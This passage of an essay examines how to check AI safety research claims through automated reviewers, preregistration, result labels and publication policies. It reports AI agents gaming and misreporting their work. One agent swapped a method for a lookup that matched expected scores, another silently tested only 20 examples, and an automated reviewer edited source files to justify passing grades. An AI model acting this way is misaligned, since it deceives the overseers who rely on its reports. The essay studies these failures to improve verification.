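The most instructive case for a reviewer is the one where the agent replaced the method with a lookup. The lookup matched the expected scores, so the numbers would have agreed with both the logs and the original paper. Only someone who read the code would have noticed that the agent had never used the method. Similarly, switching off the framework's check on numbers lowered its average score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while switching off its check on logic lowered it by 5.5.

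The framework's own checks classified the runs as clean or faulty, and the paper does not compare these results with independent human judgments. Some of the 17 runs marked faulty may therefore be false alarms, and some of the 13 marked clean may contain faults that the checks missed.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) compared an automated reviewer with people. They chose projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its behavior. AI safety researchers hope to use such work to detect dangerous aims, and its claims are fairly easy to test by rerunning code. The 30 projects were 10 replications and 10 open-ended studies by AI agents, and 10 sets of code by people.

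The automated reviewer reran each project and filled in a checklist on whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, whether the results could be reproduced, and whether they held for other models or data. Human experts did the same work independently. The automated reviewer found 67 of the 87 faults that the experts found, plus 51 they had not reported. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could not see the code, or could see it but not run it.

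In one project, an agent reported a score of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had tested only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert had missed this. In another, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its explanation, although the relevant measure was −4.2%.

Running the code can also dispel a suspicion. Human experts criticized one project for switching to a different model without justification. The code switched only if the first model failed to load.

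The 51 additional faults are probably not all equally serious. The automated reviewer ran three times and recorded a fault if any run found one, which makes false alarms more likely. Some disagreements concerned repetitive code, which has little bearing on whether a result is true. The three experts rated the automated reviews above 4.7 out of 5, but all three co-wrote the paper, and only one of them assessed each project.

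The people also found 20 faults that the automated reviewer missed. For example, a report listed +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but the figure came only from the translation task. A reviewer who only searched the results for 0.13 would have found the number and could have missed the error.

### Automated auditors make mistakes too

In October 2025, Agents4Science had an AI coding agent audit a submission's code. The code named four models, gpt-5, o3, o4-mini and gpt-4.1, all of which OpenAI had released by August 2025. The agent reported that none of them existed in OpenAI's public service "as of January 2025", rated the problem critical, and concluded that other people could not reproduce the work without access to private systems. It was evidently relying on what it had learned in training, and checking OpenAI's list of models would have corrected the mistake.

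The same audit also correctly identified a more important problem. The submission contained no experimental outputs, only a link to another site, so nobody could check the reported numbers from the submitted files. An editor needs to check each of the audit's findings separately, because rejecting them all over the model names would have lost this one, and accepting them all would have meant telling the authors that they had named models that don't exist.

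An auditor can also alter the material it is judging. In early trials, the automated reviewer that Bai and colleagues built sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a passing grade, despite instructions not to. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated these edits, and the researchers also restricted access to the files and used version control to detect changes. A conference that uses such tools should give them a copy of the submission and compare it with the original afterward.

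A review can report accurate numbers and still be wrong elsewhere. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 helped with the paper itself. The model presented correct tables from the results files, but in the same responses it made three unsupported claims about how the study was structured. It sounded equally confident throughout, and the author noticed only because its account of the experiment was inconsistent. Steps 3 and 4 of the procedure depend on this kind of information about a study's design, so a reviewer who uses an AI assistant should look up those answers in the paper.

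### Do reviewers have the time?

One objection is that reviewers don't have time to do all this. Human experts in the interpretability study needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and more than 3 hours for many of the projects done by people. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025. Checking each one once at 2.2 hours would take about 47,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work for one person.

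This is a good argument against asking reviewers to rerun every paper, but it doesn't apply to the first four steps. A reviewer already has to read the abstract and the description of the test, and by following those steps in the invented paper, they would have found the problem with all three claims before opening a file.

Software can do some of the tracing. *VeriLoop* (2026) applies several mechanical checks before it uses any language model. They flag a number if:

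- the log records a loss and the paper reports a gain;
- the paper cites a particular log that does not contain the number;
- an average and its spread do not appear together in the log;
- it has three or more decimal places and appears in no log.

These checks cost almost nothing and would catch many copying errors. They wouldn't catch a placeholder that a script had written to the log.

AI agents can also rerun experiments faster than people. The automated reviewer in the interpretability study usually took less than half an hour for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people. Agents have also become good at this work. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* declares a benchmark of scientific reproducibility tasks solved, although its makers first had to fix some grading errors. When an agent reruns the experiments, a person only has to check the faults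 it reports, which is usually quicker than searching for them.

Authors can also do some of the checking, since they know where their numbers came from. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) promises to release its raw logs and an audit that checks every figure in the paper against them. The language model that drafted the manuscript also did the audit, so it matters that others will be able to rerun it.

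A reviewer who has the logs but little time can trace the numbers in the abstract and then a random sample of the others. If one number in five has no proper source, a sample of ten will include at least one such number 89% of the time. If only one in 20 has no proper source, the chance falls to 40%. A reviewer without the logs can still list in the review the numbers that nobody outside the team has been able to trace.

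## What would preregistration fix, and what would it not?

A reviewer who has traced every number in a paper still can't tell how many other experiments the authors tried first, or whether they predicted the result or explained it afterward. Preregistration is meant to settle this. Researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, usually through a service such as OSF or AsPredicted. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, as long as the authors follow it.

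Medicine adopted preregistration first, and the US registry of clinical trials now holds more than half a million entries. Psychology followed after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports that in one large replication project, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This suggests that preregistration works, although researchers who preregister may already be more careful.

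### Turning a projected result into a test

In the invented table of expected results, the authors predicted that a filter would block 95.0% of harmful requests in Spanish, a number they chose only because it seemed plausible. They could turn the prediction into a test by registering this plan.

| Part of the plan | What the authors commit to |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The filter blocks 95% of harmful requests in Spanish. |
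| Measure | The share it refuses of 400 requests, which Spanish speakers who have never seen the filter will write after the registration date |
| Threshold for failure | The prediction fails if the filter misses 29 or more of the 400. |
| Check on usefulness | It also fails if the filter blocks more than 20 of 400 ordinary requests. |
| Stopping rule | Each request runs once, and nobody looks at the count until all have run. |

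A filter that blocks 95% of such requests would miss 29 or more about 3% of the time. One that blocks only 90% would miss fewer than 29 about 2% of the time. Missing fewer than 29 would therefore multiply the odds that the true rate is 95% rather than 90% by about 41.

The stopping rule matters because early results vary widely. A filter that blocks 90% of requests has a 39% chance of blocking at least 19 of the first 20. Researchers who checked the count as they went could stop at 20 and report a block rate of 95% or more.

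The plan should also separate a failed prediction from a failed run. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reserves the verdict "NOT_SUPPORTED" for runs that worked correctly and missed their registered criteria, so a crash can't be mistaken for a negative result, or a negative result for a crash. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) fixes the wording of the claim for each possible outcome before collecting data. It reports that all three of its first-stage criteria failed.

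Suppose the filter blocks 352 of the 400 harmful requests. The paper would print "predicted 95%, measured 88% (95% interval 85% to 91%), prediction failed". The reader learns how well the filter works in Spanish and that the paper's authors were too optimistic by about 7 points, which helps in judging their other predictions.

### A safety forecast and its outcome

OpenAI has done something close to this with a real model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next response. They used automated graders to count how often it showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They registered these rates on OSF as forecasts of the rates in real ChatGPT conversations from 7 to 21 days after release, as judged by the same graders.

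| Kind of misbehavior | Forecast per 100,000 responses | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm content | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and the researchers say that errors this large limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

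The paper's main hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat a simple rule that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on the registered score, which averages over all 20 (p = 0.66). The paper also reports that the forecasts did better than the rule in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging, but nobody can identify those cases before release. Without the registered score, it would have been easy to present the 8 out of 11 as the main result.

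The second hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts. They did, with an initial p-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake that had made those estimates worse. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they write that this result "should not be described as confirmatory". They also corrected a mistyped rate that had favored their method in the main comparison.

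The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation after the model's release and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the forecasts were blind to the results, though not all of them were made before release. Readers can compare both versions in the paper.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. An audit of about 700,000 responses found none. But the conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is weak, because the calculator hacking that the audit found in simulated conversations for an earlier model was fairly common. Registering the assumption made it visible to readers but did not test it.

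### Early attempts in machine learning

*The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) invited machine learning papers with no experimental results. Reviewers judged the argument and the planned experiment, and authors ran the experiment only after acceptance. The workshop followed a small trial in computer vision in 2019 and a pilot at NeurIPS 2020. Despite the workshop's name, papers reviewed this way are usually called registered reports.

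Registered reports have been slow to spread. Several years ago, Gundersen checked the top 20 AI journals for a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. Gundersen found no good argument against introducing them, but noted that they don't suit some work, such as theory, exploratory studies and new ideas that researchers want to publish quickly. They also fit badly with conferences that have one deadline a year, because researchers need time to do the experiment between the two rounds of review.

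Ordinary preregistration needs no reviewers, so it is easier to adopt. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part form for researchers who train predictive models. Before training, they state the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before testing, they describe the finished model, report any changes to the plan and say whether they have already used the test data.

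They illustrate the need for the first part with predictions of how far social media posts will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because few posts are shared that often, while a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report the first as a success and leave out the second.

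Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey data, then interviewed them. Several had trouble committing to a plan. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one because of the form. Five of the six saw benefits, and four mentioned that the form would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results.

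Three of the six students said they would respect the plan if the test score were disappointing. The other three described adjustments that would reuse the test data, which would bias the score unless they reported it. They said this right after an exercise designed to prevent such reuse, so a form alone may not be enough. The study included only six students from one university, for 90 minutes each, so it can't show how common this is.

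### Cheap experiments and selective reporting

Vaccaro's paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for preregistering experiments on the behavior of AI agents. Many alignment studies are experiments of this kind. For example, researchers put a model in a dilemma and count how often it lies. Vaccaro lists the choices researchers make that could change such a result.

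| Stage | Choices open to the researcher |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model, version, randomness settings, limits on length and time |
| Surroundings | Memory, tools, system instructions, number of agents |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, amount of context, order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, number of samples |
| Responses | How to interpret them, when to retry, what to do with refusals |
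| Analysis | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot studies to mention |

Even one of these choices can change the result substantially. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, answers 30 harmlessly and gives 10 harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers is 10% if the researcher counts refusals as responses and 25% if the researcher excludes them. Both methods are defensible, but a researcher who decides after seeing the numbers can choose the more convenient one.

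To show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. The test had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all showed humanlike anchoring and present them as a robustness check. The demonstration, which Vaccaro calls illustrative, shows what selective reporting could achieve but doesn't measure how often researchers do it.

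Experiments with AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave researchers many choices. Studies with people allow fewer attempts because recruiting participants costs money, and ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun but leave fewer choices because their questions and scoring are fixed. If a safeguard does nothing, and each wording of a test has an independent 5% chance of showing a significant benefit, a researcher who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does.

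Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to record:

- the exact model versions, settings and full text of the prompts;
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses;
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- how they will treat refusals and malformed answers, and the instructions for any AI judge;
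- every variant they will use to check robustness, with a promise to report all of them;
- which data and code they will share, and a statement that data collection has not begun.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes it easier to search for a good result. Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless in such cases. Vaccaro also rejects others' claim that publishing the code is enough, because rerunning it shows that the reported version gives the reported result but reveals nothing about the versions the authors abandoned.

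Both replies seem right, but researchers who can easily run 2,430 versions have a better option. They can register the whole set and report all the results, which is much more informative than registering one version and hoping that it is typical. Vaccaro recommends this where it is feasible.

### A registered tautology is still a tautology

The company that tested its filter on prompts generated from the filter's own 20 patterns could have preregistered that test. It could have predicted a block rate of at least 99%, fixed the number of prompts at 1,000 and published the outcome beside the prediction. The prediction would have come true, but it would also have come true for a filter built from 20 random words and tested the same way, so preregistration would have left the likelihood ratio at 1.

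Preregistration can also miss a forgotten placeholder. If a team predicts 95% and a programmer puts 0.95 into the script until the real data arrive, but never replaces it, the reported value will match the prediction because both came from the same guess.

Hofman and colleagues warn that preregistration could even make such results more misleading if readers take it as a sign of quality. They also note that a researcher can register a measure that poorly predicts success in practice. One remedy is to state in the plan what score a useless safeguard would get. The filter company would have had to write "100%", and might have noticed the problem. Reviewers of a registered report could also notice it while there was still time to change the test, but ordinary preregistration involves no reviewers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that covers whether the developers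 publicly registered a design before building the test, including the intended claims and how they would select tasks. Such a plan would at least reveal that the test cases came from the filter's rules.

### Plans written after a private pilot

Preregistration doesn't prevent researchers from trying 50 prompts in private, registering the one that worked and running it again. Vaccaro's template includes a question about pilot tests, but it relies on researchers to answer honestly. Collecting new test cases after registration, as in the Spanish example, helps because nobody can have tried them beforehand. It doesn't help if the researchers have already found a prompt that reliably makes a particular model look safe.

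*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop an experiment on current models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released. In the paper's data, the median wait for a qualifying model would have been about ten days.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 by whether AI wrote them, though presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models picked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower only about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a false effect if the models labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as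 lower in at least 53% of cases.

| Task | False effects on one model | Still there on the next model | Share of all valid results with a false effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) | 24% |

The last column, counted from the paper's full results, helps to interpret the others. In the food task, a combination chosen because it worked on one model was hardly more likely to work on the next than any other combination. The 27% that remained is mostly due to the low threshold, which a result could easily cross by chance with only 100 diaries. In the review task, choosing combinations this way still seems to have helped, though 6 out of 23 is a small number.

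Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Seven combinations gave a false effect on the last model before registration, but only one of them did so on the first model after it.

This is a good method for claims about language models in general, or for research that uses them as measuring instruments. It is less suitable for many safety claims because they concern a particular model. A company can't find out whether a model is safe to release by testing the next one.

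### Exploration, amendments and dates

Much safety research begins when someone notices behavior they didn't expect, and they can't preregister that observation. Models also change quickly, and a company may withdraw the one named in a plan before the experiment starts. Defenders of preregistration usually reply that researchers can still explore and amend their plans if they label the exploration and date the amendments.

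*Alignment Backfire* (2026) labels its first study exploratory and preregisters the next three. It registered two updates to the last study because models had to be replaced. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments and states that readers should not treat the other as preregistered evidence.

Dividing work into planned and unplanned can be too crude. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) distinguishes decisions made before any data existed, decisions made before the relevant data but after other results, and decisions made afterward. The middle category is common when experiments are easy to run. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), for example, registered some rules for three random seeds after the result for one was already known. The other two seeds are still informative, but the first can't test a rule that may have been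 written to fit it.

Amendments can also change a verdict, as the treatment of empty answers did in *IatroBench*. Readers can see this because the paper prints each registered test beside the one the researchers ran. Reporting failed predictions honestly is just as useful. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) predicted that a kind of alignment training would leave performance on three tasks nearly unchanged, and reports that the prediction was wrong for two.

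A study can be called "preregistered" even if no outside service holds its plan. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the word means a dated file in the project's own records, as the paper explains. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) relies on version control dates, which the computer's owner can alter. The researchers had also written a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but they found no evidence that anyone had ever connected it. Filing a copy of the plan with OSF or AsPredicted takes little effort, and readers then don't have to trust dates the researchers recorded themselves.

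### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considered a registry where researchers would submit plans before running experiments, ideally to a linked journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. Researchers could then see which ideas had already failed, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of small negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

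Scher concluded that a registry's drawbacks probably outweighed its benefits. Readers can learn little from a failed experiment unless a competent team ran it, so somebody would have to review the entries, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some work private. A registry might also draw attention to dangerous research, and researchers should not have to publish a dangerous result because they had registered the experiment. Scher suggested cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

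No dedicated registry for AI safety experiments seems to exist as of December 2026. The nearest precedent is the *Anti Publication Bias Registry*, a wiki where people in the effective altruism movement could record experiments before knowing the results. Thomas and colleagues mention a public registry of analyses that use language models, but only as something for the future. The new Alignment Journal might be a natural partner for a registry, though it has started by inviting submissions of selected papers.

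The lack of a special registry is not much of an obstacle, since several of the studies above used OSF or AsPredicted. But these services don't provide an easy way to find every safety experiment that someone registered and never published. A shared keyword on OSF would take almost no effort and make some of these experiments easier to find, but only if the researchers chose to use it.

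## How should results be labeled, and who should require it?

A label shows readers what kind of support a statement has. Authors can add labels at any time before they submit a paper, whereas they have to preregister a study before they see the data. Some papers already carry such labels, and several researchers want conferences, funders or journals to require something similar.

### Two papers that label their claims

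*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of language model testing and safety. It also proposes a theory of why a score can improve while the property it is meant to measure does not. A table lists the status of each part of the theory.

| Part of the theory | Status | Limit stated in the table |
|---|---|---|
| A formula listing what might separate a score from its target | Working hypothesis | It specifies no universal direction or lower bound. |
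| The idea that selecting models by benchmark resembles training on a reward | Testable analogy | It motivates studies of whether the target improves along with the benchmark. |
| An "Alignment Trilemma" of three goals | Engineering taxonomy | It is not an impossibility theorem. |
| The expectation that capability and safety vary differently | Exploratory, currently indeterminate | Ten models cannot settle the direction or size. |
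| The expectation that open and closed models differ | Exploratory pattern | It assumes that estimated values do not drive the result. |

The third row heads off a likely misunderstanding, because "trilemma" usually implies that nobody can have all three things at once.

Ulurmak and Kurban also label individual numbers, with less success. They compare ten models on seven measures and mark 13 of the 70 values with a dagger to show that they are estimated. A second table, which gives the source of every value, lists 27 as "estimated" and 5 as "mixed". They explain that the two markings are distinct because a composite can combine reported and estimated parts. This accounts for the 5 mixed values, but 19 of the values listed as "estimated" in the second table have no dagger in the first.

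The difference affects one of the paper's observations. Robustness against an attacker who gets 100 attempts ranges from 0.15 to 0.52, while capability ranges only from 0.86 to 0.92, and the authors use this contrast to illustrate their theory. Only one of the ten robustness values has a dagger, but the second table lists eight as estimated, including the 0.52. The two reported values, 0.15 and 0.37, belong to models with the same capability score, 0.91, so the contrast may well be real, but it rests on two models instead of ten.

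Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, describe a procedure for deciding whether a company should use an AI system for a particular job, and report a pilot in a bank. They sort their claims under four tags: "Established" for earlier published work, "Documented" for the pilot, "Proposed" for their design, and "Hypothesis" for seven numbered conjectures. The first conjecture is that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, and a smaller share as the drafts get better. They suggest testing this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. For one part of the pilot that had not been fully graded, they write that "results are pending and none are claimed".

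The "Documented" tag is too broad, though. It covers a paper that reported that the average effort of rewriting a bank procedure fell from 27.4 hours to 2.9. The people responsible for the procedures estimated both figures, and nobody timed the work. The estimates for doing it by hand cluster at 17, 25 and 33 hours, which the authors take as a sign of coarse guessing. They say this in the body of the paper, but the abstract reads "from an estimated 27.4 to 2.9 hours", so a reader could easily take the 2.9 as measured.

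The same tag applies to a real measurement whose precision nobody can determine. Human graders found that 1.6% of the sentences in one model's credit memos had no support in the sources, against a limit of 5% for unrestricted use. Ali and colleagues disclose that the pilot did not record sample sizes. The 1.6% could come from one unsupported sentence in 62 (a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 8.6%, which extends well past the limit) or from 16 in 1,000 (1.0% to 2.6%).

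### Six labels and a rewritten caption

Six labels would cover most results that authors use to support a safety claim. The set is a synthesis proposed here, not an existing standard.

| Label | Meaning | What the authors should add |
|---|---|---|
| Proved under stated assumptions | The result follows logically from the assumptions. | The assumptions, and which of them somebody has checked in the real system |
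| Implementation checked | The code did what its specification says on chosen inputs. | What the checks covered, and whether planted faults made them fail |
| Simulated | The result comes from a model of the system or its surroundings. | The model's main assumptions |
| Projected | The authors expect the result and have not measured it. | Its origin, such as a trend or a guess |
| Measured | The authors observed the result in a test that a useless safeguard would probably have failed. | The number of cases, who wrote them, who judged them, and the model version |
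| Independently replicated | A separate team measured it again and got a compatible result. | Who did so, and what they changed |

The filter that blocked 1,000 of 1,000 prompts generated from its own patterns should be labeled "implementation checked". Its makers might choose "measured" because they ran it, but the result doesn't meet that definition, since a useless filter built and tested the same way would have scored just as well. The label would stay the same if another team reran the same prompts and got 1,000 again, because only a measured result can become an independently replicated one. The bank's hours are "projected" because nobody measured them, even though they concern work that people had done before.

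The hypothetical paper about a filter that blocks scores above 0.8 can show the labels in use. Suppose its main table has this caption:

> The filter stops 100% of high-risk requests, 87.0% of harmful requests, 95.0% of harmful requests in Spanish and 65.9% of persistent attackers.

All four numbers appear to come from tests, but only one of them measures how well the filter recognizes harm. An accurate caption would read:

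> We label each result for the filter by its kind of support. *Implementation checked:* no request that scored above 0.8 reached the chatbot, as the blocking rule requires. *Measured:* the filter blocked 870 of 1,000 harmful requests (95% interval 85% to 89%) written by people who had never seen it. *Simulated:* the filter would stop 66% of attackers who get three tries each, if each try independently had an 87% chance of being blocked. *Projected:* we expect the filter to block most harmful requests in Spanish but have not tested any. Nobody outside our team has repeated these results.

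The new caption is more than three times as long, but most of the extra words give facts that a careful reader would otherwise have to look for. It also drops the 95.0%, because a decimal place is too precise for a guess. Authors who want a short caption can put the labels in a column of the table instead, which is safer because people often copy a table without its caption.

Ulurmak and Kurban label a simulated result well in a figure about repeated attacks. The curves show the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once if each attempt independently has a 1%, 3% or 5% chance of success. Even at 1%, the probability reaches 63% after 100 attempts. They write in the caption that the curves are "mathematical illustrations, not measurements of named models".

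### Claim inventories and disclosure tiers

Voluntary labels depend on the people who have the most to gain from leaving them out, so others have proposed requirements. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart proposed that AI developers declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One such assumption is that the evaluators got the best possible performance out of a model. This assumption was false for GPT-4 Turbo's first score on CyberSecEval 2, and declaring it would at least have helped readers see what to ask about.

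Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the NeurIPS conference to enforce a similar duty. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. Their rules would apply when a paper argues in its abstract, conclusion or policy discussion that a highly capable model is safe enough to deploy, is below some danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. Reporting a benchmark score without such a claim would not trigger the rules. They define a model as highly capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A smaller model is also covered if the paper reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks or strategic deception, whatever the result.

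With each such paper, authors would submit a claim inventory that lists the scope of each safety claim, the materials someone would need to check it, and the sources of uncertainty. The scope statement would have to say which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, and which other parts of the system were switched on. Authors would also choose one of three disclosure tiers, and reviewers could challenge that choice.

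| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase risk. | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, for everyone | The full claim |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but outsiders can review the material in confidence. | The material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong claim with qualifications |
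| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible. | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, and not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen and cannot show the test to anybody. Under the last tier's rule, it may report that it ran the test but may not conclude in the paper that the model is below the danger threshold. This seems right, because a good reason for secrecy does not make hidden evidence more convincing to people who can't see it.

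Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the rules over three years. In the first year, authors would only have to answer five new questions on the existing author checklist. Most would need minutes to answer that they make no claim of the kind the questions cover, and the others might need several hours. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review confidential material for at most five papers. In the third, accepted papers would carry a visible label: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim".

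These labels describe access to the evidence, not its strength. A filter tested on prompts derived from its own rules would qualify as "Publicly Reproducible", since anyone who reran the test would get 100%. The inventory would at least show reviewers the prompts, and they might recognize that the prompts came from the filter's rules. It would help more to add a sixth question, suggested earlier for preregistered plans, asking what score a useless safeguard would get.

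### A code of conduct with a scoring rubric

The code Navaie proposed in July 2026 covers more kinds of paper and requires more of them. Seven of its eight principles concern openness, complete reporting, claims proportionate to the evidence, independent verification, durable storage of data and code, red teaming, and tracking uncertainty. Its rubric scores a paper on each principle as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the standard).

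The eighth principle appears in the list of principles as "epistemic hygiene", which includes clear labeling of conjecture. The rubric summary lists it as "decision relevance", which covers whether authors state what their claims imply for decisions. None of the thresholds in that summary mentions labeling conjecture, so a paper could apparently score full marks without labeling its own.

The code requires more as the stakes rise. Exploratory work must label its conjectures, include a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures also needs a red-team report and either independent replication or a determined attempt by others to break the result. Claims used to justify deployment must meet all eight principles, unless a committee documents that publishing something would be dangerous. The committee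 members must then sign a public record of what they are withholding, with a date or condition for reconsidering. A well-documented restriction can therefore satisfy the code's openness principle, but Vishwarupe and colleagues would also require the authors to weaken their conclusion.

To find out how common good practice is, Navaie read ten alignment papers and coded each for five markers.

| Marker | Papers | 95% interval for the share |
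|---|---|---|
| Discusses residual risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Meets the marker for openness | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Meets the marker for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Navaie argues that the upper limit of 28% is enough to show that independent verification cannot be common. That follows only if the ten papers are representative and the single coder made no mistakes. Even then, if one alignment paper in five cited such verification, a random sample of ten would contain none of them 11% of the time. The marker also counts only verification that the paper itself cites. Other teams usually repeat a result after the paper is published, too late for it to cite them, so the true share of verified results could be higher.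 The 9 of 10 figure is no more reliable, and Navaie describes that marker as a deliberately low bar, which a substantive limitations section is enough to clear.

Navaie calls the figures indicative and is working on a preregistered study of at least 30 papers with two coders. For now, the pilot is a reason to do that study but supports very few conclusions about the field.

Navaie separately tried the rubric on eight influential papers and writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group. In the paper's table, the averages for the four groups were 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 out of 2. Uncertainty tracking did score zero in all four. The claim about verification is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, which the third principle is meant to prevent.

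### A journal that prints the reviewers' caveats

A journal can also do part of the labeling instead of leaving it all to the authors. On October 22, 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the new journal was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers and publishes a review summary with every paper.

According to the Alignment Journal's earlier plans, one of the reviewers writes this summary, which runs about one to three paragraphs and includes the paper's weaknesses and caveats. The authors may argue for changes, but if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors, they can only withdraw the paper. So if a team published the claim "the filter stops 95.0% of harmful requests in Spanish", they couldn't stop the reviewer from adding that nobody had tested it.

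The Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria also require authors to present caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, for example in the abstract. If the authors have not shared code or data that others would need, the reviewer should alert readers in the summary.

Few of the papers that most need such a summary will get one from this journal. It publishes mainly theoretical and conceptual work. Its editors reject benchmark papers before review, as well as evaluations that make no theoretical advance, so they would reject the hypothetical filter paper. The reviewers' caveats should be more useful for theorems, because readers may need to know that nobody has checked an assumption in a real system.

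### A ban for leftover notes

arXiv, the online repository where AI researchers commonly post papers before peer review, relies on punishment. Under a rule from May 2026, authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains clear signs that they did not check an AI system's output. One such sign is a leftover note that the data in a table are illustrative.

A note of that kind is strong evidence that nobody read the paper carefully, and the rule gives authors a good reason to check their drafts. But it penalizes the note, when the real problem is the invented table. Suppose three teams each receive an AI-written draft with an invented table and a note below it saying the data are illustrative. The first team reads the draft and runs the experiment. The second reads it, deletes the note and submits the invented table. The third submits the draft unread. The ban applies only to the third team,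 whose readers at least have a warning, although the second team did something worse.

The rule could also discourage honest labels. Authors sometimes print made-up numbers to explain a method and say in the caption that the numbers are illustrative. Such a caption shows that somebody checked the table, but a nervous author might still remove the word "illustrative" for fear of breaking the rule. arXiv could prevent this by stating that a deliberate label is never an offense.

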